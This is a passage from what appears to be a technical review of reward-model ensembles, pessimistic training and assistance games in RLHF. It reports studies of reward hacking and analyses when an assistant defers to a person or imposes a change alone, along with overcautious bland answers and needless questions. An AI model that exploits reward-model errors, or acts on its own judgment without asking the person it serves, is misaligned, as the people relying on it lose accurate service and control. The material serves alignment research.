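Shared errors remain the main problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors. Using that uncertainty to choose new comparisons worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the members being similar, since all of them had started from the same language model.

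Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* They train one language model to write responses that are hard to challenge, and another to write rival responses that make the reward models disagree. The resulting pairs are candidates for more human labels. In small experiments with a synthetic judge in place of people, this search found more pairs on which the ensemble reversed a clear preference. The result may differ from the earlier one because the method generates pairs that cause disagreement instead of selecting them from a fixed pool. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that ensemble members can agree on a wrong preference, and a search for disagreement will miss those cases.

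A more diverse ensemble takes more training and memory. Duan and colleagues object to ensembles because a developer has to train and store several large models. Five separate reward models with 8 billion parameters each need about 80 gigabytes of memory in total at two bytes per parameter. Five heads on one base, like Yan and colleagues', add only about 41,000 parameters if each is a single linear layer on 4,096 features. But heads that share a base also share most of its mistakes, so this smaller ensemble gives the least protection against the errors that matter most.

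*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that more conservative training on a fixed dataset can lead to more reward hacking when training later continues on the model's own new responses. "Conservative" here means staying close to the original model, not judging responses by their worst score, so the result isn't evidence against worst-case rewards. It is still a good reason to test the whole training process instead of assuming that a cautious first stage makes the next one safe.

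### Model error or indecision

A set of rewards represents indecision when its members differ in how they weigh values such as accuracy and kindness. Two such rewards can score the same response 8 and 2 without either being wrong. If the scores come from two models trained on the same labels, at least one of them is wrong, so the difference reflects error rather than indecision.

| Set | What its members differ in | What it represents |
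|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues' five heads | Random assignment of training examples | Model error |
| Ensembles from different seeds | Random starting points | Model error |
| *Provably avoiding over-optimization* | The part of the data each model saw | Model error |
| MaxMin-RLHF and *SharedRep-RLHF* | The group of people | Disagreement |
| Benavoli and colleagues' two utilities | One person's criteria | Indecision |
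| Models that assign undecided votes by different rules | What the undecided might have chosen | Indecision |

Yan and colleagues' toy experiment assumes an ideal annotator who always knows the best of eight responses, and the reward models are still wrong. Since this annotator is never undecided, the set of reward models can't be representing the annotator's indecision.

Pessimism makes sense when reward models disagree because of model error. Training favours responses that some model overrates, so a response on which the models disagree is suspect. This reasoning doesn't apply when the rewards differ because the annotator is torn. A and B each have a real advantage, and penalising both because the rewards disagree about them leads to C, which the annotator wouldn't rank first however they settled the conflict. If a developer puts both kinds of reward function in one set and applies maximin,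 training will steer away from legitimate trade-offs as well as responses that exploit model errors. It would be better to train a small ensemble for each way of weighing the criteria, apply pessimism within each ensemble, and then choose between the resulting rewards by a separate rule. Nobody seems to have tested this on language models, and it multiplies the number of reward models to train.

### Asking the user

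A chatbot can also ask what the user wants. Suppose the user knows which of the two functions is theirs, and having to answer a question reduces the reward by 1. Asking then earns 8 − 1 = 7 under both functions. It scores higher than C under both, maximin selects it, and it ranks first for every weight on accuracy between 1/6 and 5/6.

A single averaged reward can't show this benefit. It assigns 5 to both A and B, so learning which one the user prefers appears to add nothing, and asking appears to be worth only 4. This may be the best practical argument for keeping a set of rewards, but it depends on the user being able to answer. A user as torn as the annotator would be burdened with the question and gain nothing from it.

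Benavoli and colleagues study when an assistant should act and when it should ask, using an assistance game that builds on the "off-switch game" of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The assistant has learned about a person's utility from their past choices and has found a change that might improve on the status quo. It can make the change, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then accepts the change or stops it. The assistant's payoff is the person's resulting utility.

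Suppose the proposal is equally likely to be better than the status quo by 3 or worse by 2. The expected gain is 0.5 from acting, 1.5 from deferring to someone who never errs, and 1.0 from deferring to someone who errs 20% of the time. The assistant should act alone only if the person errs more than 40% of the time. An assistant that treats the proposal's gain as exactly 0.5 expects 0.5 from acting and 0.4 from deferring to the person who errs 20% of the time, so it never asks.

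Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of this game, in each of which an assistant learned from 30 noisy preferences generated by a randomly drawn utility function. With point estimates of the utilities, the assistant never deferred, which follows from the payoffs. With any of three approximations to full Bayesian uncertainty, it sometimes deferred, and the three led to similar decisions. This second result is more useful because it suggests that even a crude measure of uncertainty is enough to make an assistant defer.

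The simulations gave the person a single utility function, so they didn't include anyone torn between criteria. They are still relevant to indecision because a conflicted person who is forced to choose looks like a careless one, and carelessness is a reason for an assistant not to defer. A Bradley-Terry model assigns exact rewards and treats a predicted probability of 0.6 as noise in the person's choice. An assistant that relied on it would therefore have the least reason to consult people on the questions they had struggled with.

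Benavoli and colleagues also prove a version for incomplete preferences. The person has several utilities and keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better by the dominance rule in use, such as being better on every one. Any errors are normal noise on each utility. An action is dominated if another is better by the same rule. The results are:

| | Person makes no errors | Person makes errors |
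|---|---|---|
| Assistant is certain | Deferring is never dominated | Deferring is always dominated |
| Assistant is uncertain | Deferring is never dominated | It depends on the case |

They conclude that allowing incomparability restores the results for a single utility. This slightly overstates the result. An uncertain assistant with one utility does best by deferring to someone who makes no errors, but with several utilities, deferring is only guaranteed not to be dominated, and other actions may be undominated too. For example, if a proposal is better by 3 on accuracy and worse by 3 on kindness, carrying it out is not dominated, so the theorem allows an assistant to impose it without asking. A developer who wants the assistant to ask in such cases has to add a rule requiring it.

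The result also assumes that asking carries no penalty. Benavoli and colleagues show that when messages do carry a penalty, an assistant with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who makes no errors, and an uncertain assistant defers only if the expected benefit exceeds the penalty.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses interval dominance to decide when a language model should commit to an answer. Several small adapters on one frozen model each give a probability for every candidate answer, so each candidate has a range of probabilities. A candidate is ruled out if its highest probability is below another's lowest. The model commits if only one candidate remains, and otherwise returns all that remain. The rule has no threshold to set, but adding adapters can only widen the ranges, so the number and variety of adapters affect how readily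 the model commits. The ranges also reflect model error, so the method would identify questions on which the adapters differ, whether or not any annotator found them hard.

### What a single reward offers instead

Tie models and fuzzy grades avoid nearly all of this. A tie model gives each response one reward, so a developer can use it for reinforcement learning or to pick the best of many samples without a new rule, a common zero or an ensemble. A fuzzy grade becomes one number before training starts. For the ten annotators, both tie models and FGD-Align's equally weighted target favour A, even though the undecided votes could have gone far enough towards B to reverse that result.

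The drawback is that the reward no longer shows which pairs people found hard. A tie model predicts how often people will call a pair tied, and a developer could have the chatbot ask the user whenever that probability is high. But a model with a single tie parameter would give A and B, which each have an average reward of 5, the same tie probability as two near-copies of A. Asking about the near-copies would only annoy the user. Fuzzy grades also hide contested pairs once they are converted to single numbers.

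### Signs of a badly chosen set

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bland answers | Maximin applied to each response, with a wide set | How often the chosen response ranks first under no function in the set |
| Constant questions to the user | Interval dominance, or ranges that reflect model error | How often the chatbot asks about pairs that annotators decided easily |
| Results that hinge on one extreme member | A minimum over many functions | Whether choices change when each function is left out in turn |

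Blandness is hard to see in average scores because C is no one's worst answer. It shows up when people compare the trained model's responses with those of a model trained on either function alone. C would lose to A among people who care most about accuracy and to B among people who care most about kindness.

The annotation data can help us judge whether a chatbot asks too many questions. If annotators were undecided on 30% of pairs and the chatbot asks a question on 60% of similar prompts, at least half of its questions concern matters that people could settle without help.

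The extreme member is the most dangerous of the three, because adding a function to the set looks harmless. Suppose a third function gives A and B a reward of 3 and C a reward of 0. The lowest scores for A, B and C become 2, 2 and 0, and maximin now ranks C below both. A developer who adds functions to be thorough also makes the language model more cautious, because the lowest score tends to fall as the set grows. If the scores for a response are normally distributed, the lowest of 5 is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 is 1.9 below.

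Deleting the extreme function can be a mistake when the set represents indecision, because that function may be the only one that gives much weight to kindness. In an ensemble that represents model error, the developer can use held-out votes to identify a bad member. To judge an outlier in a set that represents indecision, the developer has to show annotators some pairs that the function ranks differently from the rest and ask whether they could accept its ranking.
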